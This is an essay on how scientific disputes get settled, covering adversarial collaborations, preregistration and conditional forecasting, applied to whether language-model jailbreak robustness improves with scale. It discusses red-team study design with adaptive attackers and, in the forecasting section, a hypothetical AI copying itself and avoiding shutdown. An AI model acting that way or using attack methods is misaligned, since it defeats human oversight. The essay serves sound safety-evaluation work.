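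Supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation too. Some of them have since helped plan a follow-up in monkeys and mice. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes that plan, in which the workspace theory makes no strong prediction about what happens when an image disappears. This could be a reasonable correction, since a theory should change when a prediction fails. It could also be the kind of after-the-fact retreat that Kahneman described. A new prediction that could fail would help tell the two apart.

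The dispute also became more hostile in public. The consortium had presented its first results to an audience in 2023, in what Quanta Magazine called a "stagy showdown" with no winner. Soon afterwards, more than 100 academics called integrated information theory pseudoscience, a charge that Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examined in *Nature Neuroscience*. The New York Times (2025) reported that the study had run into the conflicts its organisers had hoped to avoid.

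More brain recordings could not have resolved the argument about pseudoscience. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where and when each theory predicts brain activity, because the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly. Someone who considers integrated information theory unscientific because nobody can test its core would therefore hold that view whatever the experiment found.

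The consortium declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Everyone signed the same account of the measurements, but the two camps endorsed no joint claim about consciousness. Work from outside the consortium has not settled the question either. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact, and attributes this more to the field's measurements than to its theories. According to Radboud University, the consortium was releasing its full dataset and analysing a second large experiment when the results appeared.

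### What could explain the different outcomes?

Four features might explain why the collaborations on goals and income reached joint claims and the one on consciousness did not.

| Feature | Goal setting | Income | Consciousness | Robustness and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides had conflicting data, not conflicting frameworks | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Researchers could isolate a hidden difference | Yes | Yes | Not so far | Probably |
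| Both sides accepted predictions as binding | Partly | Informally | Yes, in detail | Not yet |
| The public stakes were low | Yes | Partly | No | No |

The table's three finished collaborations can't prove that any of these features mattered, because four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways. Other differences could also explain the outcomes. For example, the collaborations on goals and income each had three authors, while the one on consciousness had dozens. Castille also mentions that the participants were curious and did not dislike each other. The earlier collaborations on the Linda problem, eye movements and working memory provide a rough check on some of these ideas.

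#### Conflicting data

Latham and Erez agreed on what participation and performance meant, and Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed on what happiness meant, so when their results conflicted, each pair could sensibly look for what differed between their studies. The consciousness researchers disagreed about what consciousness is, and they had no such pair of conflicting results to reconcile. Ferrante and colleagues note that support for any theory often depended on the methods researchers chose.

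The earlier cases show that conflicting data is neither enough nor always necessary. In the eye movement study, the believers and sceptics had conflicting data, but their experiment found nothing that explained the conflict, and the believers kept their view. The working memory groups had rival frameworks, yet their predictions became more alike.

The robustness dispute meets this condition for some claims. The size claim has conflicting measurements to explain, such as the opposite trends that *INFUSE* found in different model families. On the capability claim, the available correlations agree closely, so the two sides mostly disagree about what a weak correlation means. The race claim also involves the conflict over how secure a defence has to be.

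#### A hidden difference

Latham and Erez could change the instructions and test the effect. Killingsworth's team could not make people happy or unhappy, but its data were detailed enough to distinguish happy people from unhappy ones. Researchers may therefore be able to reveal a difference with a fine enough measure, without an experiment that varies it. The Linda collaboration also found such a difference, in the unrelated categories, and both men narrowed their claims as a result. The consciousness researchers have possible explanations for the failed predictions, such as the small number of electrodes in visual areas, but they could not add electrodes to their patients' brains, which is one reason for studying animals.

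Robustness researchers are in a better position. They already have several plausible moderators, including safety training, the attacker's budget, the type of task and whether the attacker adapts to the defence. On open-weight models, they can vary these one at a time and repeat the test thousands of times. They have less control over the leading commercial models, because only the developers can remove safeguards or change the training.

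The income study also suggests looking beyond the average. Suppose attacks succeed on 30 of 100 harmful requests with a small model and on only 10 with a large one. Suppose also that those 10 include the most dangerous requests, and that attacks on them work as easily as before. An optimist looking at the average would see a threefold improvement, while a sceptic looking at the most dangerous requests would see none. Publishing results for each request would show that both were right.

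Looking for moderators also carries a risk. Latham and Erez eventually considered about eight differences. If a team tests eight that have no effect, and accepts any with a p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false discovery is about 34%:

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

Robustness researchers could easily list more than eight. They would need to confirm any moderator they found on models they had not yet tested.

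#### Binding predictions

The consciousness collaboration had by far the strictest predictions and the least agreement at the end. Killingsworth and Kahneman had only an informal hypothesis and an agreed income threshold. In these cases, binding predictions did not produce a settlement, but they let everyone see what each theory had got wrong. Supporters of integrated information theory admitted in writing that one of their predictions had failed.

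The problem was that the two camps had committed themselves to predictions but not to giving up their theories. Between a theory and its prediction there is usually a linking assumption, such as that the relevant network produces synchrony at a certain frequency. Let q be the probability that this assumption is right. Suppose the prediction is certain to succeed if both the theory and the assumption are right, and that otherwise it fails equally often whether or not the theory is true. Then:

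Bayes factor against the theory after a failure = 1 ÷ (1 − q)

If people are 90% sure of the assumption, the failure lowers the odds that the theory is true by a factor of 10. If they are 50% sure, the factor is only 2, and someone who started out 90% confident in the theory should still be about 82% confident. The two sides should therefore record how sure they are of each linking assumption before they see the results, when neither knows whether it would benefit from doubting one.

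Later collaborations are trying to specify more clearly how results bear on theories. Ferrante and colleagues call for a formal way to combine evidence from different predictions and methods. A newer project, Intrepid, has adopted one for its comparison of integrated information theory with two other theories. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) explains that the theories' leaders register all their predictions and that a Bayesian method chosen in advance will score them.

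Neither side of the robustness dispute has yet committed itself in this way. Doing so should be easier for them than for the consciousness researchers, because their claims about size and training already predict test results. Few linking assumptions are needed to get from "larger models are harder to attack" to a measured attack success rate. The main one is that results for the tested attacks and tasks also hold for others, and the two sides could state in advance how far they accept that.

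#### Public stakes

Few people cared about goal setting, except perhaps managers. The income question attracted much more attention and still produced a joint claim, so public interest alone does not prevent one. But the participants had little to lose by accepting the result, because Kahneman had retired and the explanation preserved most of what each side had found. In the consciousness study, leading researchers were testing theories they had spent much of their careers on, and a loss would have been public.

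Despite the high stakes, the consciousness researchers finished the experiment and published it together. The charge of pseudoscience came from a much wider group of academics. High stakes may therefore hinder settling a dispute more than they hinder collaborating on it, although a single case is weak evidence.

The robustness dispute clearly fails this condition. Companies can lose customers if their models prove easy to attack, and a finding that robustness improves with capability would give them an argument for spending less on safeguards. Sceptics who build defences also have an interest, since they will find it harder to raise money if people believe that scale will solve the problem. A small group of optimists and sceptics could probably still agree on a joint claim, but persuading companies and governments to accept it would be harder, especially if they could dismiss the group's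 members as having something to gain.

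## Do preregistration and Registered Reports make findings more reliable, and can AI research use them?

Preregistration and Registered Reports limit bias by restricting what researchers can change after they see their data. A single team can use them, unlike adversarial collaborations, which limit bias by making opponents agree on a test. Psychologists have used preregistration and Registered Reports long enough for others to check how well they work, but AI researchers have used them much less.

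### How flexible analysis produces false positives

A false positive is a result that shows an effect where there is none. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a single test of an effect that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of producing one. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Someone comparing small and large models can easily have 20 possible analyses, from five tasks, two ways of counting attack attempts and two rules for leaving out unusual models (5 × 2 × 2). These analyses share data, so the chance of at least one false positive is below the 64% expected from 20 independent tests, but it can still be far above 5%. This can happen even if researchers run only the analysis that seems most sensible after looking at the data, because different data might have led them to choose another. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken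 call this the "garden of forking paths".

The errors add up across a field. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. If they run one planned test per hypothesis, they find 80 true effects and 45 false ones, so 36% of the positive results are wrong. If they can choose from 20 independent tests per hypothesis, they may find all 100 true effects but also about 577 false ones, so 85% of the positive results are wrong.

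Selective publication produces false findings even when every team is careful. If 20 teams each run one planned test of an effect that doesn't exist, using a 5% significance threshold, on average one will get a false positive. If only that team publishes, readers see a single successful study.

A preregistered plan specifies the main analysis in advance, so readers can tell a planned test from one that the researchers chose later. But researchers can still leave a disappointing study unpublished. Registered Reports address both problems because the journal accepts the article before the results exist. After the study, reviewers check only whether the researchers followed the plan and drew reasonable conclusions. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* was the first journal to try this, and it published such articles from 1976 to 1992. The modern format began in 2013, and 295 journals had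 adopted it by June 2021, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021).

### Registered Reports and positive results

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published replications of 100 studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

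Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles, which they found by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis". The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% is too high to be a full record of what psychologists find. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect would support only 80% of them. The 44% is plausible. With the same chance of detection and a 5% false positive rate, it is what one would expect if 52% of the hypotheses were true:

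0.80 × 0.52 + 0.05 × 0.48 ≈ 0.44

The gap between the two figures still overstates what the format achieves. Psychologists often use Registered Reports to check findings they doubt, and 41 of the 71 reports were replications. Authors who know a journal will publish their article may also test riskier ideas. Replications explain only a small part of the gap, though, because only half of the 30 original studies supported their first hypothesis.

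### Preregistration without advance review

The evidence for ordinary preregistration is weaker. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) and Toth and colleagues (2021) both found fewer positive results in preregistered studies, but they counted Registered Reports among them. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) left Registered Reports out. It matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 non-preregistered ones from the same year that cited similar work, and found almost no difference in how often results were positive. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) found a modest difference among 2,006 sports science articles from 2024.

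| Comparison | Type of advance plan | Positive results with a plan | Positive results without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both types | 64% | 79% |
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both types | 48% | 66% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistration only | 69% | 68% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Any preregistered study | 45.5% | 56.7% |

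The rows are not directly comparable, because the teams counted different things. Scheel and colleagues took only the first hypothesis in each article and counted partial support as positive. Van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly every result in the ordinary studies, including minor ones that researchers had little reason to exaggerate. This probably lowered their figure for ordinary studies and may have hidden a real difference.

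They did find that preregistered studies were better planned. More of them used a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs (55%, compared with 23% of the ordinary studies). Their median sample was also larger, at 216 people compared with 116.

Bennett and colleagues describe the difference they found as too small to matter in practice. But in their data, 28% of preregistered studies reported a hypothesis that failed outright, almost twice the 15% of other studies that did.

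### Plans that researchers do not follow

One reason for the weak results is that many researchers depart from their plans without saying so. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined articles that earned a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans because they were hard to identify or lacked basic details. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plan exactly, one disclosed every change, and 24 had at least one change that the researchers did not fully disclose.

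The undisclosed changes most often concerned the analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies), which are among the main choices a plan is supposed to settle in advance. Other changes were trivial. For example, one team planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and disclosed the error.

Later research found similar problems. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology*, examined 300 studies and found that plans often lacked detail, undisclosed changes were frequent, and neither problem had improved over time. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared the hypotheses in 459 plans with those in the published articles. It found that 52% of the studies omitted a registered hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. In sports science, Bennett and colleagues found that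 93 of 134 preregistered articles with a hypothesis had registered either no hypothesis or a different one.

A change of plan can improve a study if the researchers disclose it. Bennett and colleagues had planned to double-check 10% of the articles they coded. When the checks showed disagreement on about 4% of the data, they decided to check every article and reported the change.

These findings suggest that preregistration works only if plans are detailed and somebody compares them with the finished article. Even a plan that researchers ignored has some value, because without it nobody could have discovered the changes.

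### Better methods or better researchers?

Soderberg and colleagues (2021) examined whether advance review is also associated with better studies. They asked 353 researchers to each rate one Registered Report and one comparable article, drawn from a set of 29 reports and 57 articles. The researchers read the introduction and methods first and gave some ratings before seeing the results.

The Registered Reports scored higher on all 19 criteria. The difference was large for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality, but small and uncertain for the novelty of the question.

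Researchers who choose Registered Reports may be more careful than others. Soderberg and colleagues partly addressed this by taking half of the comparison articles from the same lead authors as the Registered Reports. But those authors may have used the format for their most careful projects. One of the study's leaders warned that nobody had assigned studies to the format at random. The Center for Open Science, which quotes his warning, employed him and promotes Registered Reports.

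Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large clinical trials from before and after 2000, when researchers had to start registering them in advance. The treatment showed a benefit in 17 of 30 earlier trials (57%) and 2 of 25 later ones (8%). Registration was compulsory, so the drop can't have come from careful researchers being more likely to register. But the sample is small, and other things changed too, including the treatments.

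Randomised trials would give a clearer answer. The Center for Open Science is running some at journals through *The Registered Revisions Project*, but they test a related format in which reviewers approve the plan for extra work they have requested. For Registered Reports, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026) found only limited evidence in psychology. Registered Reports very likely get more null results published and probably improve methods. Preregistration alone makes bias easier to detect, but the evidence that it reduces bias is mixed.

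### A dispute that preregistered tests narrowed

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so people who have just used self-control do worse on the next task that needs it. In a well-known 1998 experiment by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, some hungry students had to eat radishes and resist chocolate. They gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who could eat the chocolate kept trying for about 19.

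By 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues could combine 198 tests of the idea. The average effect size, d, was 0.62:

d = difference between the two groups' averages ÷ standard deviation within the groups

With an effect of that size, the average person with fresh self-control does better than about 73% of people with depleted self-control. Critics argued that the effect size was inflated because journals had mostly published the tests that found an effect.

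Hagger then led a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, and a journal approved the plan before the results existed. The depletion task required participants to respond to certain words containing the letter "e" but not to others. The 2016 results showed an effect of 0.04, with a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.15.

Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, another leading supporter of the theory, replied that the task had not depleted anyone. In the older version, participants first got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to resist the habit. The computer version skipped the first stage, so participants had no habit to resist. The organisers had consulted Baumeister about the procedure, but this did not commit him to accepting the result.

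Vohs later led a preregistered test herself. It had 3,531 participants across 36 laboratories, each of which used one of two procedures meant to deplete self-control. The planned analysis, published in 2021, gave an effect of 0.06, which was not significant. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of about 0.30, roughly the size the team had expected. When the team did not apply its rules for excluding participants, the effect rose to 0.08 and became significant. Without a plan, supporters and critics could each have reported whichever analysis favored their view. Because the team had registered its exclusion rules, readers knew to treat the first analysis as the main test.

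Also in 2021, Dang and colleagues reported a preregistered test in 12 laboratories with 1,775 participants. They used different tasks and found a significant effect of 0.10. The three projects reached different verdicts, but their estimates are close together and at most about a sixth of the earlier average. Effects this small are beyond the reach of a single ordinary laboratory. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study needs roughly:

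participants per group = 16 ÷ d²

This gives about 42 people per group for an effect of 0.62 and 1,600 for an effect of 0.10.

Michael Inzlicht, who had published on ego depletion for years, wrote publicly about losing confidence in the theory, while Baumeister continued to defend a revised version. The large tests have still narrowed the dispute, because a supporter now has to argue that longer or more demanding tasks would produce the large effect that the short tasks in those tests did not.

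Preregistration settled how to analyse the data, but not whether the test was fair. The same could happen in a robustness study. If large and small models resisted attacks equally well, an optimist might argue that the attacks were too weak to reveal a difference. The two sides could prevent this dispute by agreeing beforehand on a check, such as showing that the attacks succeed against a model both consider vulnerable.

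### Early attempts in AI

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, note that these workshops were a trial of Registered Reports, because reviewers accepted papers before the authors ran their experiments. Registered Reports are harder to organise than ordinary preregistration, which needs only a time stamp and no reviewers.

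Gundersen (2021), in *The Case Against Registered Reports*, found that none of the 20 top-ranked AI journals offered Registered Reports, though 18 encouraged authors to share code and data.

Despite the title, Gundersen concludes that there is no case against the format, only limits to its use. The format does not suit theoretical work or exploratory research with no hypothesis yet. The extra review takes time, which matters when several teams are racing to publish the same idea. Most AI conferences also have one deadline and one round of review a year, while Registered Reports need two rounds. A test of the size claim or the training claim would be an experiment with a clear hypothesis, so of these limits, only the delay and the conference schedule would apply.

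Gundersen also rejects the idea that AI research is too theoretical to need the format, citing an earlier survey in which 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental. A later proposal, *Taming the Beast*, recommends Registered Reports for applied machine learning.

Hofman and colleagues focus on studies that train a model to make predictions. Researchers normally guard against false success by testing the model on data it has not seen, but they can still choose a question that makes the model look good. In earlier work on how widely social media posts spread, one model predicted with almost 100% accuracy whether a post would be shared at least 10 times. A model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. Few posts reach 10 shares, so a model can score well on the easier question by nearly always predicting that a post won't.

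Their solution is to register the study in two stages. Before training, researchers record the question, the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare with their own. They can then build the model however they like. Before the final test, they register the finished model, confirm that they have not used the test data, and report any changes to the original plan.

Six doctoral students tried a preregistration template in 90-minute sessions, using survey answers to predict depression in teenagers. Several had to be reminded to choose one approach rather than list the options they might try. All but one saw benefits in preregistering. But when the researchers asked what they would do if the final result was disappointing, half described steps that would reuse the test data, which would make the result unreliable unless they reported the reuse. A template can't prevent this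 mistake if the people filling it in don't understand its purpose.

### Choices that are specific to AI experiments

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) considers experiments that replace human participants with AI models. Researchers choose the model and version, the prompt's wording, how randomly the model picks words, how much reasoning it can do and which tools it can use. They also decide whether to repeat failed requests, how to treat refusals and how to convert written answers into data. Many of these choices have no obvious default, and readers can't see the alternatives the researchers tried.

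To show how much this matters, Vaccaro tested AI models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Psychologists commonly measure it with an index:

anchoring index = difference between the typical estimates after a high and a low number ÷ difference between the two numbers

Suppose people who first see the number 500 typically estimate 360, while people who first see 100 typically estimate 200. The index is 160 ÷ 400 = 0.4, which is within the usual human range of 0.3 to 0.6. An index of 0 means no anchoring, and a negative index means estimates moved away from the number.

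The simulation covered every combination of nine models, three prompts, three distances between the number and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430

The results ranged from reversed anchoring, to no anchoring, to anchoring stronger than people usually show (an index above 1.0). A researcher could therefore report either that AI models behave like people or that they don't, depending on which defensible set-up they chose.

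Testing several models does not solve the problem if the researcher chooses which ones to report. Suppose four of the nine models show anchoring and five do not. The researcher could pick three models that all show it (4 possible sets) or three that all lack it (10 possible sets), and claim "consistent results across three models" either way.

Arbitrary choices explain only part of the wide range. Some models may be more prone to anchoring than others, and some questions may produce more of it. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether AI models show anchoring. A plan for robustness research should also distinguish the differences being studied, such as model size, from those that should not affect the conclusion, such as small changes of wording.

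### What the template asks for

Vaccaro proposes a template that makes researchers record these choices before they collect data.

| Part of the plan | What researchers record | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Models and settings | Exact versions, access dates, randomness settings, and limits on length, time and retries | Switching to a model or setting that gives better results |
| Prompts | The complete wording, including background instructions and examples | Rewording a prompt until the expected answer appears |
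| Development history | How many prompts and which models they tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses | Presenting the end of a long search as a first attempt |
| Main analysis | The outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it | Choosing the most favourable of several measures |
| AI judges | The judge's version and instructions, and what to do if judges disagree | Changing the judge after seeing its scores |
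| Exclusions | How to treat refused, filtered or garbled answers | Dropping inconvenient answers |
| Wider checks | Every model, prompt and setting they will test, and how they will combine the results | Reporting only the versions that worked |
| Later stages | Rules for what to do after each possible pilot result | Inventing the next step after seeing the data |
| Openness | What they will share, and a statement that data collection has not begun | Registering a finished experiment |

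The part on later stages allows some flexibility. For example, researchers can say in advance that they will switch to harder questions if a model gets more than 90% right in a pilot.

In a jailbreak test, a refusal usually means that the safeguards worked, whereas in most behavioural experiments it is a missing answer. Excluding refusals from a jailbreak test would therefore remove most of the evidence that a model is robust.

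Recording complete prompts is also a problem if they contain working attacks. Registries can time-stamp a document and keep it private, so researchers can prove what they planned without publishing it. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, raises the related worry that researchers might feel bound to publish dangerous results, or might reveal something by withdrawing a registered study. Researchers could avoid both problems by committing in the plan to publish success rates and costs but not the attacks themselves. The post concludes that a full registry would probably not be worthwhile, and suggests small grants for writing up negative results instead.

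Van den Akker and colleagues found no significant difference in effect sizes or null results between preregistered and other studies, although Vaccaro cites them among the evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. The better argument for a detailed template is that, in their study of 300 plans, more comprehensive templates usually led to plans that other researchers could follow.

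### When an experiment costs a dollar

Horton and colleagues (2023) doubt that preregistration is useful for experiments on AI models. If an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". High costs normally stop researchers from running an experiment repeatedly, and they think preregistering a plan makes sense only where each experiment is a serious commitment.

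Vaccaro replies that low costs make a plan more necessary, because nothing else discourages researchers from searching for the result they want. At those prices, 20 independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist would cost $20, take 10 minutes and have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Spending $59 and about half an hour would raise the chance to 95%. Vaccaro also points out that researchers now widely register reviews that combine published studies, even though reanalysing existing studies costs almost nothing.

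The objection is partly right, because critics can also repeat a cheap experiment. If the original result was a fluke, new data will probably expose it. But if the result depends on one unusual prompt, anyone who reuses that prompt will get the same result. Critics would have to try other prompts and models, and few have the time. Sharing code lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't show them what the authors tried first.

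Low costs make it easier for researchers to run an experiment, see the result and then register it as a prediction. The template asks them to disclose earlier tests, but they can lie. One safeguard is to register predictions about an unreleased model, because nobody outside its developer can have tested it.

Automated attacks on small open-weight models can cost very little, so researchers could search through thousands of versions. Tests by human experts can take hours for each model, which makes repeating them much harder, but researchers can still choose among many ways to analyse the results. Both kinds of experiment therefore need a preregistered plan.

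### Leaving attackers free to improvise

A preregistered robustness study should fix the analysis in advance but let attackers choose their methods as they go. Real attackers adapt, so a study that told attackers exactly what to do would be a poor test of robustness. An attack that works has found a real weakness, even if the attacker tried 19 other methods first. The analysis needs to be fixed because an analyst who tries 20 analyses and reports only the one that worked may be reporting an effect that doesn't exist.

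*TOP 2025*, an update to a set of guidelines on research transparency, makes this easier to express. It replaces the single term "preregistration" with three practices, which are registering a study, sharing its protocol and sharing its analysis plan. Robustness researchers could write a strict analysis plan and a protocol that leaves the choice of attack open. Combined with the two stages that Hofman and colleagues propose, this could work as follows:

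1. Before any attacks, the researchers register the models, the harmful requests, the attackers' budget, the definition of success and the analysis.
2. The attackers use any methods they like within the budget and log every attempt, including the failures.
3. If they claim that an attack works broadly, they register its final version privately, and the researchers run it once on requests the attackers have not seen.
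4. The researchers carry out the planned analysis and label anything else as exploratory.

The third step matters because an attack may succeed only on the requests used to develop it. This step is unnecessary if the question is only whether anyone can break a model within the budget.

The budget also has to stay fixed. If attackers got extra time whenever they had not yet broken a large model, large models would look weaker than they are. The organisers can allow extra time only under a rule that they registered in advance and apply to every model.

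Free-ranging attacks create one more source of false positives, because the judge that decides whether an attack worked can make mistakes. Suppose it wrongly counts one failed attempt in 1,000 as a success, independently each time. An attacker who makes 1,000 failed attempts then has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The plan should therefore require a second check of every apparent success, by people who do not know which model produced the response.

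## Can conditional forecasts reveal what would change each side's mind?

A preregistered plan records how researchers will analyse a result, and conditional forecasts can add what each side expects to believe afterwards. Before a test, a sceptic can write down how likely they would consider the claim that robustness improves with scale after a favourable result and after an unfavourable one. Everyone then knows how much the test matters to that sceptic. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tried this with a bigger disagreement, over whether AI will cause human extinction.

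### The AI risk collaboration

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, estimated the risk of extinction. The experts thought AI was much more dangerous than the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that participants had not spent long enough engaging with the opposing arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up designed to test this.

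The organisers recruited 22 people. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group had 11 researchers who worked on AI safety or were familiar with AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

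The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023:

1. Participants forecast the main question, and the sceptical group read essays arguing that the risk was serious.
2. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls.
3. Participants and staff collected about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which events would settle by 2030.
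4. Staff turned the most promising ones into 33 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each, estimating how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.
5. Participants spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

The median sceptical participant worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptical group's median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

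Even this small movement owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Psychologists' adversarial collaborations have changed people's minds somewhat more often. About a third of the participants Isch and colleagues surveyed reported some change of belief.

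Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and people may be able to summarise an argument without understanding it deeply.

### Measuring the value of a crux

Let U be the main event, here a catastrophe by 2100, and let C be a possible crux. Each participant estimated P(U), P(C) and the probability of U if C happens. The probability of U if C does not happen then follows, because the two conditional probabilities must average out to the overall one:

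P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. This person thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid being shut down by 2030, and would put the risk at 28% if it did. To be consistent, they must put the risk at 15.7% if it didn't.

The value of information (VOI) is the amount by which people expect the answer to a crux to improve their forecast:

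VOI = P(C) × K[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × K[P(U if not C), P(U)]

K[a, b] = a × log(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much accuracy a forecaster loses by giving a probability of b when the right probability is a. It uses logarithms, so it treats a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% as substantial. The VOI in the example is 0.0045 with base-10 logarithms.

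That number means little by itself, so the team compared it with the value of a perfect answer, which would tell the person whether U will happen:

maximum VOI = −[P(U) × log P(U) + (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))]

For someone at 20%, the maximum is 0.217, so the crux is worth about 2% as much as a perfect answer. That made it a relatively good crux in this study.

A crux can be informative for both people and still leave them as far apart as before. The team therefore also measured the value of discrimination (VOD), the amount by which two people expect the answer to reduce their disagreement. If their probabilities for U are p and q, the disagreement D simplifies to:

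D = (p − q) × log(odds of p ÷ odds of q)

VOD = D now − [w × D if C + (1 − w) × D if not C]

Here w is a compromise probability for C, calculated from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. VOD is positive if they should expect to agree more once they know the answer, and negative if they should expect to agree less.

### How little the best cruxes would achieve

The table gives median results for five of the cruxes, all with a deadline of 2030. The value to each group is a percentage of the maximum VOI, and the last column compares the VOD with the initial disagreement.

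| Possible event | Value to concerned group | Value to sceptical group | Expected effect on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | Falls by 5.35% |
| Superforecasters come to see at least a 5% risk from AI | 0.43% | 1.15% | Falls by 0.57% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% | Rises by 10.33% |
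| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 0.29% | 0% | Rises by 1.64% |
| A language model never describes violence, whatever the input | 0.49% | 0% | Rises by 1.31% |

The crux in the first row reduced disagreement the most. One of its two versions ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. In the pair with the median result, the concerned person put the risk at 22.9% and the sceptical one at 0.2%. Their estimates would be 30.5% and 0.22% if the evaluators found these abilities, and 19.4% and about 0.20% if they did not. Using a compromise probability of 22% for the finding, the expected gap falls from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they reduced the original gap by 5.35%, although that percentage refers to D.

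Most of the expected agreement comes from the case in which evaluators find none of these abilities and the concerned group worries a little less. The median sceptical participant would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators did find these abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that.

Each group's most valuable crux with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If AI safety researchers became less worried, the concerned group would learn a lot, but the median sceptical participant would learn nothing. Such a question tends to widen the gap between the groups, because the researchers will probably not change their minds, and the concerned group would then become slightly more worried while the sceptical group's view stayed the same.

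Part of the reason for these small effects is arithmetic. People's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so:

chance of later reaching at least x ≤ current probability ÷ x

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can consistently assign at most a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%. Estimates about robustness can shift more. Someone who gives a 30% chance to the claim that robustness improves with scale can consistently assign up to a 33% chance to ending up 90% sure of it.

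Much of the disagreement was also about the distant future and what evidence to trust. The groups gave fairly close probabilities, 40% and 30%, for a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, and the sceptical group by 2450. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptical group wanted precedents or demonstrations. A reader of a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that the concerned group may not favour theory in general, because anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why the future will be different.

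### Finding better cruxes

The last crux in the table, on robustness, required a model that never described violence and still performed well on other tasks, with evidence from both attacks and theory. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and would put the risk of catastrophe at 8% if it happened, compared with about 24% if it didn't. But several said the theoretical evidence was what mattered, because it would show that researchers understood how language models work. A model that survived every attack might not have reassured them without that evidence. Because the question combined two conditions, the forecasts don't reveal how much robustness itself matters to either group.

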